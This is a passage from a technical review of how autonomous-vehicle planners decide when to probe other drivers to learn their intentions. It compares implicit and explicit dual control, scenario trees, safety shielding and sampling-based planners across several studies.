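Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, used POMCPOW to plan a motorway merge with one hidden number, the willingness of the driver behind the gap to make room. They ran 500 trials of each strategy in a more detailed simulator. With uncooperative drivers, a car that always assumed cooperation caused a hard brake in 65.2% of trials, while one that estimated the driver's cooperation caused none. A car that always assumed the worst also caused none, with either kind of driver. It even merged sooner in front of cooperative drivers, because it sped up to get ahead of them. Inference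 therefore prevented many hard brakes compared with always assuming cooperation, but had no measurable value on hard braking compared with always assuming the worst. Kruse and colleagues note that they designed the scenario to produce a conflict. Inference should be worth more in traffic where a car that assumes the worst would wait for a gap that never comes.

### What tree search gives up

The list of actions has to be short. In the 2020 study, 1,000 simulations spread evenly over ten actions would give each action 100. Dividing those among about seven outcomes leaves roughly 14 simulations to plan the step after each outcome, or one or two for each of the ten actions available there. The search actually runs more simulations along the most promising lines, so it plans better there than an even split would allow. Its depth limit of 40 steps covers 30 seconds, nearly the whole task, but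 it compares actions carefully for only a few steps and follows a simple default policy for the rest of each simulation.

The beliefs inside the tree contain few samples for the same reason. With nine other vehicles there are 72 hidden numbers, and a branch that 14 simulations pass through has only 14 samples to represent the car's belief about all of them. If the search has too few samples to capture how a probe would change that belief, or too few simulations to find the better decision that follows, it evaluates the probe as a pure loss. POMCPOW can choose to probe, but it isn't guaranteed to do so whenever probing would help.

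Two theoretical results offer partial reassurance about POMCPOW, though neither proves that it converges. Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019), in *Sparse tree search optimality guarantees in POMDPs with continuous observation spaces*, proved that a simplified algorithm with the same kind of weighting converges to the optimal policy, but that algorithm expands every node of its tree and is too slow for practical use. Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, bounded the error from replacing exact beliefs with C weighted samples. The probability of exceeding a chosen error is at most of the order of Cᴰe^(−tC), where D is the planning depth and t depends on the problem and the accuracy required. The formula does not directly involve the number of possible states or observations, which helps for a freeway with 72 hidden numbers. But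 the bound becomes useful only once C is large enough for the exponential to outweigh Cᴰ, which can take a great many samples at a depth of 40.

Some newer driving planners use QMDP again because it treats each sampled future separately after the first action, so a processor can search many of them in parallel. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduced planning time to 14 milliseconds this way, compared with 259 and 503 for two fuller POMDP planners. On the hardest scenes of nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, it scored 84.2 with reactive traffic, and the other two scored about 83.

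That result provides little evidence about probing, because the modeled car cannot provoke reactions from other drivers. In Jin and colleagues' planner, other road users follow paths predicted before the search begins, whatever the car does, and the two rival planners used the same predictions. The car might still learn which path a driver is on. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that QMDP cannot fully capture active information gathering. On RockSample, a standard test in which a robot must check rocks before deciding which to collect, they added a reward for reducing entropy and scored 16.8, against 13.4 for DESPOT. Adding that reward is explicit dual control, and designers must again decide how much to reward information.

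## Cars that probe only when it lowers expected cost

To reward a car for gaining information, a designer must choose how much each bit is worth. Hu and Fisac avoid this choice by having the car minimise only the cost of the task. The car plans over a small tree of possible futures and updates its belief along each branch. In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023) add a safety system and test the method on small robot cars. In both versions the car steers and accelerates continuously, so it can edge towards a lane line, which the freeway planners could not do with their ten actions.

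### A driver as a blend of simpler drivers

The response model treats a driver as a blend of a few simple driving policies. In the highway example, the "distracted" policy ignores the robot car's safety, while the "focused" one makes room when the robot tries to merge ahead. The driver's action at each step is

u = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the actions of the two policies and θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown weights. If the focused policy would brake at 4 m/s² and the distracted one not at all, a driver with a weight of 0.75 on focus brakes at 3 m/s². Each policy is noisily rational, so these are the likeliest actions and not certain ones.

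The hidden state also includes a discrete mode, which in this example is the lane the driver prefers. Each mode has its own policies and weights. Blending the modes would be wrong because a driver who might be heading for either lane is unlikely to drive down the middle. Hu and Fisac chose the policies by hand and worked out what each driver values by approximately solving a game between the two vehicles. They note that designers could also learn these values from data.

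### Keeping the belief a bell curve

Hu and Fisac make the belief update manageable with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the spread of actions under each policy with a bell curve centred on that policy's best action. The curve is narrow if a slightly different action would be much worse for the driver, and wide if it would hardly matter.

The next physical state is then Fθ plus noise, plus terms that do not involve the weights. F measures how strongly the weights affect what the car will observe. With a single unknown weight, the variance of the belief changes from P to P′ according to

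1/P′ = 1/P + F²/R

where R is the variance of the noise. This is the rule for the simple system in which a controller observes θu plus noise, with F in place of the input.

The car can change F by moving. Suppose the unknown weight is the one on focus, with a variance of 0.25, and R is 1. If the car stays in its own lane, a focused driver has nothing to react to, so F is 0 and the variance stays at 0.25. If the car edges over far enough to make a fully focused driver brake at 2 m/s², the variance halves to 0.125. If it moves far enough to make that driver brake at 4 m/s², the variance falls to 0.05.

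The noise also depends on the unknown weights, which would make the formula invalid, so Hu and Fisac calculate the noise from a single estimate of the weights. They update the probabilities of the modes with Bayes' rule.

The approximation uses a bell curve, which has only one peak. If a driver might avoid the car either by braking or by speeding up, the model keeps one of these reactions and treats the other as very unlikely. A surprising reaction shifts the average weight but never makes the car less certain of it, because the formula for P′ does not include the reaction. The weights also have no limits. In the highway example, the starting belief about each weight has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 5, which puts about 82% of its probability outside the range from 0 to 1. A negative weight on focus describes a driver who speeds up when a focused driver would brake.

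### A tree that branches for a few steps

Each node of the scenario tree holds a physical state, a belief and one action for the robot. Below the starting node, the planner adds a branch for each mode and each of a few sampled sets of weights. It predicts how the driver in each branch would respond to the robot's action, updates the belief as if the robot had seen that response, and branches again.

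The number of branches grows exponentially, so the planner soon stops adding them. Hu and Fisac call the branching steps dual-control steps and the rest exploitation steps. During exploitation, the planner no longer updates the car's belief from the driver's actions, although the belief can still spread out to allow for drift in the hidden state. Each branch continues with a single predicted driver, who has the last sampled mode and the average weights for that mode.

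The tree for the highway example has two dual-control steps and four exploitation steps. With two modes and two samples per mode, such a tree has 16 branches and 85 nodes. Branching at all six steps would produce 4,096 branches and 5,461 nodes.

The samples also move as the belief changes. The planner draws standard values in advance, such as −1 and +1, then scales them by the belief's standard deviation and adds the belief's mean. A belief with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 gives sampled weights of 0 and 1. If a probe would reduce the variance to 0.05, the next samples lie 0.22 on either side of the new mean. The solver can therefore calculate how a small change in the robot's action would change the driver weights sampled later in the plan. Earlier scenario trees for driving left out this effect because they kept their samples fixed.

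A standard nonlinear solver adjusts all the actions in the tree together to minimise the expected cost. The car takes the first action, observes the driver, updates its belief and builds a new tree.

### How branching creates a reason to probe

The merge example from the start shows why this planner doesn't need a separate reward for gathering information. With a belief of 0.6, the smallest useful tree has one nudge and two possible responses to it.

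| Plan | If the driver slows (58%) | If the driver holds speed (42%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nudge | merge behind | merge behind | 10 |
| Nudge, then the same action either way | merge behind | merge behind | 11 |
| Nudge, then an action for each branch | merge ahead | merge behind | 7.48 |

The nudge lowers task cost by 2.52 when the car can choose a different action for each response. If the car must take the same action after either response, the nudge only adds its penalty of 1.

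A car that moves continuously also has to decide how far to nudge. A nudge of size w, from 0 to 1, adds a penalty of w and lets the car read the driver correctly with probability 0.5 + 0.4w. The original nudge is the case w = 1. If w is below about 0.31, even a favourable response leaves the belief under 0.714, so the car merges behind whatever the response, and the expected cost is 10 + w. For larger nudges, the expected cost is 11.6 − 4.12w.

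The cost therefore rises from 10 to 10.31 before it falls to 7.48. A solver that starts with no nudge and takes only small steps that lower the cost will stay at no nudge. Hu and Fisac start their solver from a passive planner's solution, which makes this failure possible. In their simulations, however, their planner drove very differently from the passive one, so the solver did not always get stuck.

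### What the theorem guarantees

Hu and Fisac prove that the policy from their tree has a dual effect, which by their definition requires only a nonzero probability that an action changes the robot's later uncertainty. The result follows because the robot's action appears in the formula for the variance of the weights and in the update for the mode probabilities.

The theorem does not guarantee that the car will choose an informative action, that its uncertainty will fall, or that a probe's benefits will outweigh its drawbacks. Even a passive car's movements provoke reactions that can affect what it later learns, but unlike the tree planner, it does not include that effect in its forecasts.

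Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the plan is generally suboptimal in how it balances learning with doing the task, because the belief updates are approximate, the tree relies on samples and stops branching early, and the solver may find only a local optimum. Unlike the full Bellman recursion, the tree guarantees only that the solver compares costs within a simplified forecast.

### Simulated drivers and pedestrians

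Both studies compare the implicit planner with four others that use the same task costs and the same method of inferring the hidden state.

- The explicit planner adds Sadigh and colleagues' entropy reward, with a tuned weight.
- The passive planner uses a scenario tree but does not update its belief from the responses it predicts.
- The certainty-equivalent planner acts on the most probable hidden state.
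- The game-theoretic planner infers which equilibrium the other person is playing and adapts to it.

The passive planner is the most useful comparison because it helps separate the value of planning to learn from the value of caution, which was not possible in either freeway study.

Hu and Fisac varied each planner's safety settings, such as its acceleration limits and its penalty for getting too close, and ran 100 simulations for each combination. They plotted cost against collision rate. The implicit planner had the best tradeoff between the two, with a collision rate below 15% even at its least cautious settings. That collision rate would be intolerable on a real road, but the planners in this comparison had no safety override.

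In one run, the car tried to overtake a driver who preferred the right lane and later switched to the left. The car's initial estimate gave a 100% probability that the driver preferred the left lane, and it could revise this only because its model allowed the preference to drift. The implicit planner approached along the middle of the road, where the driver's reaction was more informative, and then turned sharply right to pass when the driver moved left. The explicit planner also learned quickly, but got stuck in a narrow gap to the left of the driver. The planners that did not plan to learn caused a collision.

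In another run, the implicit planner overtook the driver in six seconds. The game-theoretic planner was still behind after ten seconds because it had not learned that the driver was willing to make room. This is another example of the turn-off phenomenon, in which a cautious controller never takes the actions that would resolve its uncertainty.

These simulations favoured the planner, because Hu and Fisac generated the human behaviour with the same game-solving method they had used to build the response model. The later study instead used a separate simulator whose settings the car could not access, and included behaviour that the response model did not cover. In 50 runs each on the highway and at an intersection with a pedestrian, the implicit planner still had significantly lower costs than both the passive and the explicit planner (p < 0.001 in all four comparisons).

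### When a safety override interrupts the probe

A plan with a low expected cost can still lead to a crash, so shielding adds a safety filter that checks each action before the car executes it. The designer first calculates a safe set, the situations from which a fallback manoeuvre can avoid a collision whatever the other driver does within physical limits. If the planner's next action could take the car out of this set, the filter replaces it with the fallback, typically hard braking or a sharp turn.

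The filter ignores the car's belief about what a driver will do, so even if the car is 99% sure that the driver will yield, the filter will intervene if not yielding could lead to a crash. This makes it reliable, but also likely to interrupt a probe, since the most informative actions often bring the car close to someone. A planner that does not account for the filter will choose a nudge that seems efficient but triggers an emergency manoeuvre, the cost of which was not included in the plan.

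Suppose that in the merge, nudges larger than 0.8 trigger the filter one time in five, and each resulting emergency manoeuvre adds a penalty of 15. A planner unaware of the filter still chooses the full nudge and expects a cost of 7.48. The true expected cost is 10.48, which is worse than merging behind without any test. A planner that accounts for the filter chooses a nudge of 0.8, with an expected cost of 8.30.

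Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) introduced this kind of planning, which they call shielding-aware, in *SHARP*. Their planner predicts where in the scenario tree the filter would intervene and looks for a route that avoids triggering it. In tests using human drivers' recorded paths from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, it improved average performance by at least 16% over a planner that penalised closeness but did not anticipate the filter. To keep the calculation fast, they assumed that people do not react to the car, so it can anticipate emergencies but has no reason to provoke a reaction.

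Hu and colleagues removed the assumption. At each node where they expect an override, they approximate the boundary of the safe set with a straight edge and let the car use up only a fixed fraction of its remaining margin in one step. If the fraction is a half and the margin is 4 m, at least 2 m must remain after the next step. Errors in this approximation can make the car less efficient but not less safe, because the real filter still checks every action.

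In simulation, the shielded planner had no collisions. Its average cost was 1.30 on the highway, compared with 1.61 for an unshielded implicit planner tuned to avoid all collisions. At the intersection, the shielded planner's average cost was 1.25, compared with 1.67 for the unshielded one. The safety guarantee holds only if the car starts inside the safe set, disturbances stay within known limits, and the car can observe the other vehicle accurately.

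### Recorded drivers and small robot cars

Hu and colleagues also ran the overtaking task with 50 recorded drivers from the Waymo dataset. All six planners had a safety filter, but only one accounted for its interventions in advance.

| Planner | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Implicit, anticipates the filter | 1.09 |
| Implicit | 1.35 |
| Explicit | 1.57 |
| Passive | 1.81 |
| Game-theoretic | 1.86 |
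| Certainty-equivalent | 1.89 |

The implicit planner's cost was 25% lower than the passive planner's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). It was also 14% lower than the explicit planner's, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.123).

A recorded driver follows the same path whatever the robot car does. The car can still learn by moving closer, because a driver who does not react is probably not focused on it. But probing cannot get a recorded driver to make room, and Hu and colleagues suggest that this is why the advantage over the explicit planner shrank. The test shows how the planners cope with realistic paths, but not how those drivers would have reacted to a probe.

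In the hardware trials, the partner did react, but it was another robot. Two one-tenth-scale cars drove around a track with lanes about 60 cm wide, and one tried to overtake the other. When the overtaking car came close, the other moved aside with a probability and a delay that varied between trials. Its control program differed from the response model in the planner.

Hu and colleagues ran five trials with each of five planners, and all 25 trials met the safety rules. The implicit planner that anticipated the filter balanced safety and efficiency about as well as an "oracle" that received the other car's plans directly. In a set of trials with matched settings, this implicit planner overtook cleanly, while the version that did not anticipate the filter swerved into an emergency manoeuvre and wobbled. The passive planner never overtook the other car. The certainty-equivalent planner turned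 towards the outer lane because it had been slow to detect that the other car was making way.

Five trials per planner are too few to measure the size of these differences, but they show that the method can run in real time on physical cars. A desktop computer planned ten times a second and sent its plans to the car.

### A tuned bonus or a short tree

Hu and Fisac's simulations support their objection to tuned information terms, since the explicit planner had higher costs even after tuning. In the run where it got stuck beside the driver, for example, it had reduced its uncertainty but missed the more efficient way past.

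One argument for information bonuses is that a short tree misses probes whose benefit comes late. The simulations use steps of 0.2 seconds, so the highway tree covers 1.2 seconds and models learning only during the first 0.4. In one test, Hu, Nakamura and Fisac simulated a driver with a reaction time of one second. A planner that models learning for only 0.4 seconds would not account for anything it could learn from that driver's reaction. An information bonus could still favour a probe whose benefit comes after the plan ends.

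A better estimate of the costs beyond the end of the tree would help, but it has to account for uncertainty. The *SHARP* planner uses a QMDP estimate, which lets it consider later costs but assumes that the uncertainty soon disappears. The estimate therefore includes little of the value of the information gained from a probe.

The exploitation steps cause a related problem, because once branching stops, the robot's actions on each branch suit the mode sampled there. Like QMDP, the plan assumes that the car will learn the true mode without probing, though a few steps later than QMDP does. In the merge, a tree with four dual-control steps would score four waits at 4 × 0.5 + 5.2 = 7.2. That is below the 7.48 for nudging, so the car would wait, and after replanning it would wait again. With five dual-control steps, waiting scores 7.7 and the car nudges.

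The implicit planner's designer therefore still affects how much it probes by choosing how long the tree branches and how many drivers it samples, even without setting a bonus for information. With only a few samples, the solver may find a plan that works well for the sampled drivers but badly for others. The advantage over a fixed bonus is that longer trees and more samples bring the calculation closer to the true expected cost.

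### More drivers and more routes

Computation limits how far designers can extend the tree. In Hu and Fisac's simulations, planning one 0.2-second step took about 0.48 seconds with one person nearby and 4 seconds with three. If each of three drivers has two possible modes, covering every combination takes eight branches for one step and 64 for two.

*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several drivers and lanes. It adds yes-or-no decisions to the tree, such as whether to change lanes and whether to pass ahead of another car or follow it. The solver can then compare different manoeuvres instead of only refining the one it started with, which addresses part of the local-optimum problem. In the paper's roundabout example, the car probes a driver in the outer lane, then takes its exit if the driver yields and goes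 round again if not.

These decisions make the problem harder to solve, and with three other cars, each node has 14 of them. Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the best choices, fixed those predicted with high confidence, and left the rest to the solver. This settled 76.3% of the decisions and made planning 2.5 times faster on average, with negligible loss in plan quality. They still model the other drivers as reacting only to the robot car and not to each other.

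Knaup, D'sa and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion*, replace the solver instead. Their solver starts from random plans and gradually refines them towards low-cost ones, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Because it does not follow the slope of the cost, it can handle abrupt collision penalties and consider several different manoeuvres. They tested it on small race cars and with vehicles under human control. But their planner optimises a single sequence of actions under a forecast belief, so it cannot account for the benefit of acting differently after different responses to a probe, which made the nudge worthwhile in the merge.

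## Five controllers on the same motorway ramp

Researchers have mostly tested these planners on their own tasks with their own simulated drivers, so the results are hard to compare. Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025) ran five controllers on one task in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*. A car on a ramp has to merge onto a main road with one other vehicle on it. Both vehicles follow fixed paths, so the controller chooses only how hard the car accelerates or brakes, 20 times a second. Each controller drove 600 runs, half with a cautious driver in the other vehicle and half with an aggressive one, from starting positions and speeds likely to bring the two vehicles into conflict.

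The simulated driver cruises at a preferred speed until the car comes within a set distance. A cautious driver then aims for a speed a little below the car's, which opens a gap, and an aggressive driver aims for one a little above. Random noise makes individual reactions less clear.

### What each controller adds

Robust MPC plans against the worst thing the other driver could do. The other four plan over a tree of possible futures that branches for two steps and then follows single paths, like Hu and Fisac's. The non-reactive branch controller assumes that the driver will keep accelerating or braking much as they are now, whatever the car does. The reactive branch controller predicts how a cautious and an aggressive driver would each respond to the car's planned movements, and gives the two types equal weight. Explicit dual MPC uses the same tree but adds a reward for being close to the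 other vehicle while the driver's type is uncertain. Implicit dual MPC updates the belief about the driver's type at every node and weights each branch by its probability under that belief, without adding a reward for being close.

Suppose that a reaction identifies the driver's type correctly 90% of the time and the car starts with a 0.5 probability that the driver is cautious. Over two branching steps, implicit dual MPC gives a weight of 0.41 to the path with two cautious reactions, 0.41 to the path with two aggressive ones, and 0.09 to each of the mixed paths. The reactive branch controller gives all four paths 0.25, as though the driver might change type between steps. If the starting probability is 0.9 instead, implicit dual MPC raises the weight of the all-cautious path to 0.73, while the reactive branch controller leaves it at 0.25.

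| Controller | Trajectory cost | Merges ahead | Peak acceleration (m/s²) | Planning time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 578.8 | 1.0% | 3.39 | 0.047 |
| Non-reactive branch | 314.8 | 4.6% | 2.21 | 0.324 |
| Reactive branch | 109.7 | 24.6% | 1.02 | 0.431 |
| Explicit dual | 80.6 | 47.3% | 1.52 | 0.434 |
| Implicit dual | 68.9 | 43.0% | 0.93 | 1.148 |

Trajectory cost is the sum of the penalties for straying from the desired speed and for accelerating or braking. No controller had a collision. With 600 runs per controller, chance would shift these averages by only a point or two, so the differences between controllers are real.

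Most of the improvement came from moving from robust to reactive branch MPC, neither of which uses a belief. That change removed 469 of the 510 points that separate the worst controller from the best. Explicit dual MPC merged ahead slightly more often than implicit dual MPC but had a higher cost, because it accelerated and braked harder. Qi and colleagues explain that it may probe unnecessarily. Since half the drivers were aggressive, a car that merged ahead of every cautious driver and behind every aggressive one would merge ahead in 50% of runs.

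Only robust MPC finished planning within the 0.05-second time step. An average merge under implicit dual MPC lasts 4.65 seconds and needs 93 plans, which would take the laptop in the study about 107 seconds to compute. A simulation can be paused while each plan is computed, but a real car using that laptop would finish only about four plans during the merge. The cost of 68.9 is therefore what implicit dual MPC could achieve on a computer more than 20 times as fast.

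### How much of the gain comes from probing?

The simulated driver follows the same two-type model that the reactive branch and dual controllers use to predict reactions, so the study shows how well these controllers work when their response model is right. In this model, once the car is within range, a cautious driver's expected acceleration differs from an aggressive driver's by the same amount whatever the car does, so the car can learn faster only by getting within range sooner or staying there longer.

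The "explicit" controller does not use an entropy reward like Sadigh and colleagues' car. It adds this term to the cost at each node:

C × b(1 − b) × (d² − D²)

Here b is the probability that the driver is cautious, d the distance between the vehicles, D the distance at which the driver starts to react, and C a weight chosen by the designer. The term falls as the car gets closer, so it pulls the car towards the other vehicle. The pull is strongest when b is 0.5, falls to 36% of that strength at 0.9 and almost disappears at 0.99. It continues inside the reaction distance, where the car gains no more information by moving closer. The term's practical advantage is that it gives the solver a direction to follow outside that distance. An entropy reward would be flat there, because no small movement would change what the car learns.

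In Qi and colleagues' equations, the explicit controller's belief affects only this term. When the controller calculates the cost of merging, it still gives cautious and aggressive reactions equal weight, even if it is almost certain of the driver's type. Its cost was 27% lower than the reactive branch controller's, but this cannot be because it applied what it had learned about the driver to later decisions. A likelier explanation is that the reward brought the car within range of cautious drivers, who slowed down and left it in front, so the car benefited from provoking their reaction rather than from the information in it.

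Implicit dual MPC uses what it learns, but reactive branch MPC, the controller below it in the hierarchy, keeps no belief. The 37% fall in cost between the two therefore combines the benefit of having a belief with the benefit of planning to improve it. In the merge example from the start, a car that always gave the two driver types even odds would merge behind even after seeing the driver slow down, because merging ahead has an expected cost of 16 at even odds. A passive planner, which weights its branches by the current belief without predicting how that belief will change, would use the evidence and merge ahead. The study would have needed to include such a planner to separate the two benefits.

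### Using the expensive controller only when it matters

Qi and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose between robust, reactive branch and implicit dual MPC at every step. Its inputs are the positions and speeds of both vehicles and the car's belief about the driver. To create the training data, they ran the controllers in more than 10,000 random situations and labelled each with the simplest controller that came close to the best score. The score combined trajectory cost over the planning horizon with a bonus for merging ahead. In training, they penalised the network more for choosing a controller that was too simple than for choosing one that was too advanced.

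The switching controller had an average cost of 72.3, only 5% above implicit dual MPC, and merged ahead in 44.8% of runs. It used robust MPC in 56.3% of steps, reactive branch MPC in 42.3% and implicit dual MPC in 1.4%. In a second test at an intersection without signals, it crossed first in 46.2% of runs, compared with 48.5% for implicit dual MPC and 23.9% for reactive branch MPC.

The 1.4% figure makes probing look rarer than it is, because it counts steps and a probe takes up only a small part of a merge. In a run that Qi and colleagues describe in detail, the car accelerated briefly after 0.6 seconds, saw the driver yield and merged ahead. The switching controller used implicit dual MPC for 8.6% of the steps in the same scenario. If 8.6% is typical of runs with a probe, an overall share of 1.4% means about one run in six included a probe. The share would probably be much lower in ordinary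 traffic, because the researchers chose starting conditions that made a conflict likely.

The share also depends on how the researchers labelled the training data. If they had accepted a larger gap from the best score, they would have labelled fewer situations as needing implicit dual MPC. The planning horizon was only 0.75 seconds, so any later benefit of a probe counted only through the bonus for merging ahead, whose size they also chose. The network matched the labels in 94.5% of test situations, but it could have done so without recognising the rare moments that call for a probe. If 1.4% of situations needed implicit dual MPC, a network that never selected it could still be right 98.6% of the time.

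The results also do not show how much of the improvement came from those few steps. Some of it may come from combining robust and reactive branch MPC, so the right comparison would be a controller that switched only between those two.

Switching reduced the average planning time to 0.313 seconds, still six times the length of a step. Based on each controller's average time and share of steps, reactive branch MPC accounts for roughly 80% of the computation and implicit dual MPC for 7%. Speeding up the probing computation would therefore hardly lower the average. The car waits longest for a plan, about a second, when it needs to probe, which is also when the other driver's next move matters most.

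*Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method, in which a simulated car switches between three models of another driver. The simplest assumes that the driver keeps a constant velocity. The second assumes that the driver plans around a car moving at constant velocity, and the third that the driver responds to the car's actual plan. Planning takes about twice as long with the second model as with the first, and about four times as long with the third. The car switches to a more complex model when the estimated gain in reward exceeds the extra computing time multiplied by a weight, λ. In a merge, it used the most complex model only around the manoeuvre and earned nearly as much reward as if it had used that model throughout.

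This method has some of the same difficulties as probing, though it does not involve probing. Sripathy and colleagues had to choose a different λ for each scenario, from 0.01 to 5. They also estimated the gain only one step ahead, which can undervalue benefits that come later. When the car had to make room for another driver to merge, for example, it gave up space some time before the other driver moved in.

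### Planning by random sampling

Another way to save time is to replace the tree with many simple simulations that run in parallel. *Active Learning with Dual Model Predictive Path-Integral Control* (Knaup, D'sa and colleagues, 2023) does this for ramp merging. The planner generates 3,000 random sequences of acceleration, predicts a penalty for each and averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with lower penalties. With the paper's settings, a sequence whose penalty is 10,000 higher than another's gets about 37% of the other's weight. A predicted collision adds at least 1,000,000 to the penalty, so sequences that lead to one have almost no influence on the average.

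To predict the cost of a sequence, the planner simulates it over 50 time steps with 20 guesses at the drivers' parameters and five sets of random disturbances. One plan requires 15 million predicted steps, but a graphics processor can run many of them at once. The planner produced about ten plans a second on one such processor.

Knaup and colleagues made the comparison missing from the five-controller study. They tested the dual planner against a certainty-equivalent planner and a passive planner that used the same particle filter to learn about the drivers and the same sampling method to choose actions. The car had to merge into a line of five vehicles travelling 8 m apart, in which only one driver would yield. It succeeded in 70% of runs with the dual planner, 47% with the passive planner and 44% with the certainty-equivalent planner. In a more detailed simulator, with a shorter ramp and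 up to two yielding drivers, the success rates were 67%, 31% and 37% respectively. None of the planners caused a collision.

In a run that Knaup and colleagues illustrate, the two planners that did not probe stayed beside a driver who would not yield and waited for a gap, while the dual planner braked sharply and tried another driver. The dual planner's peak acceleration averaged 2.55 m/s², compared with 1.21 m/s² for the passive planner. The results show that probing can be very useful when most drivers refuse to make room. Because Knaup and colleagues deliberately chose difficult merges, we can't tell from these results how often a car meets such traffic.

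The method is fast partly because it forecasts learning crudely. The planner calculates the average predicted reaction and updates the forecast belief as if the car had observed that average, rather than considering each possible reaction separately. Suppose a friendly driver would slow by 4 m/s and an aggressive one not at all, and the car is 80% sure the driver is friendly. The average reaction is to slow by 3.2 m/s. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 m/s, observing this reaction would raise the belief to 0.93. A correct forecast would still average 0.8, just as the merging car's average stayed at 0.6. At a belief of 0.5, the average reaction would fit both types equally well, so the planner would expect to learn nothing from a very informative test.

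The forecast therefore tends to confirm the car's existing belief. This could help the car find a friendly driver, since it favours approaching promising drivers and giving up on the others. But the planner may be merging more often because its forecast is too optimistic, not because it values information correctly. The starting belief was also optimistic, giving each driver an 80% chance of being friendly when only one in five was. All three planners started with this belief, but only the dual planner's forecast could reinforce it.

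In their later experiments with small race cars, Knaup and colleagues used the same kind of forecast. A person had the friendly car make room only when the merging car tried to enter in front of it. The passive planner merged within the 15 m limit in 7 of 12 trials, while the dual planner and a version of it with the diffusion solver each succeeded in all 12. If the planners were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The original dual planner needed 7.1 m on average to merge, and the diffusion version needed 4.3 m. Both ran ten times a second on a small onboard computer. Because the person was following a rule, the trials do not show how drivers would react if they decided for themselves.

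*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with a neural network that predicts how surrounding traffic will react to each plan. The simulated drivers followed a separate model, so the planner did not know exactly how they worked. In lane merges, the planner succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 56.25% for a passive version that used the same network. On a ramp, it had no collisions in 20 runs, while the passive version had three. The samples are small, and 56.25% is not a whole number of successes in the stated 20 runs, though both merge percentages would fit 16 runs, with 12 and 9 successes. Mustafa and colleagues do not report planning times, so it is unclear whether the more realistic predictions would be fast enough for a car.

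### Letting a network settle the easy decisions

Zhu and colleagues kept the scenario tree and shortened the search with a graph neural network, which settles the easier manoeuvre choices before the main solver starts. The network uses the connections between the problem's variables and constraints, and the planner fixes a choice only if the network is at least 95% confident. They trained the network on 1,000 solved problems from a simulated three-lane highway and tested it on 411 new ones.

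Only 0.05% of the fixed decisions differed from the best choice, and the resulting plan's objective value was never more than 0.008% worse. Solving the full problem took about 0.4 to 3 seconds, while the shortened version mostly took 0.3 to 0.65 seconds. The hardest problems benefited most and were solved up to ten times faster. In one example, the network fixed the routine decisions but predicted a lane change with too little confidence to fix it, so the solver decided whether to probe. The solver moved the car slightly towards the lane, the driver there sped up, and the car waited until that driver had passed.

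The tiny loss of quality is measured against a full solution of the same tree, and the tree is a rough forecast. The planner considers up to five other drivers, each cautious or aggressive, which gives up to 32 combinations of types. At each branching step, the tree follows only two sampled sets of reactions. More branches would represent the drivers better but take longer to solve, and even the shortened problem takes longer than the planner's 0.2-second time step. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the planner with one that does not probe, so their results show how much faster it became but not how much its probing improved the driving.

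## Deciding when to stop probing

An implicit planner, such as the one from Mustafa and colleagues, stops probing by itself once a test would no longer lower the expected cost of the task. A car that is rewarded separately for information needs another way to stop. In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) propose an information term that fades as the car learns. They use the same measure of the car's knowledge to set how much room the car leaves the other driver.

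### A penalty that fades

The hidden state is a single number θ, which runs from cooperative to aggressive driving. The car's belief about θ is a bell curve with variance P, and its clarity is

β = 1/(1 + P)

Clarity is near 0 when the car knows almost nothing about the driver and reaches 1 when it knows θ exactly. Agrawal and Panagou (2023) designed the measure in *Sensor-based Planning and Control for Robotic Systems* for robots that survey an environment, such as a drone measuring sea temperature. Clarity is easier to use in a planner than the entropy of a bell curve because it stays between 0 and 1, while the entropy can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity.

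The remaining ambiguity is 1 − β. For each candidate plan, the car predicts how its clarity will change, averages the remaining ambiguity over the plan, and adds this average to the cost with a weight λ. The other cost terms cover speed, control effort, progress and safety.

This penalty favours informative actions, but less so as the car learns. Equally good observations add equal amounts to the precision, 1/P. Suppose that P starts at 1 and each observation adds 1 to the precision. The first observation raises clarity from 0.5 to 0.67, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.8. The ninth raises it by only 0.009. Suppose also that λ is 10, that each observation adds 0.7 to the task cost, and that each gain in clarity lasts for the whole plan. Only the first two observations are then worthwhile.

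Entropy has diminishing returns too. The first of the same nine observations reduces it by 0.5 bits and the ninth by 0.08 bits, so the ninth is worth about a seventh as much as the first. With clarity, the ninth is worth about an eighteenth as much. The new penalty therefore fades faster than an entropy reward, but the designer still decides when probing stops by choosing λ.

Clarity also depends on the units of θ, as Agrawal and Panagou point out. If θ runs from −1 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a clarity of 0.8. If the designer rescales θ to run from −10 to 10, the same uncertainty becomes a standard deviation of 5, which gives a clarity of 0.04, and the penalty barely begins to fade.

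Clarity, like entropy, does not depend on the decision the car has to make. Suppose the car should merge ahead of any driver whose θ is below 0. It estimates one driver's θ at 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, which gives a 37% chance that θ is below 0. It estimates a second driver's θ at 3, with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a chance of about 0.1%. The remaining ambiguity is 0.08 for the first driver and 0.5 for the second. Probing the second driver can therefore reduce the penalty six times as much, even though the car already has little doubt that it should not merge ahead of that driver.

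### A safety margin that depends on clarity

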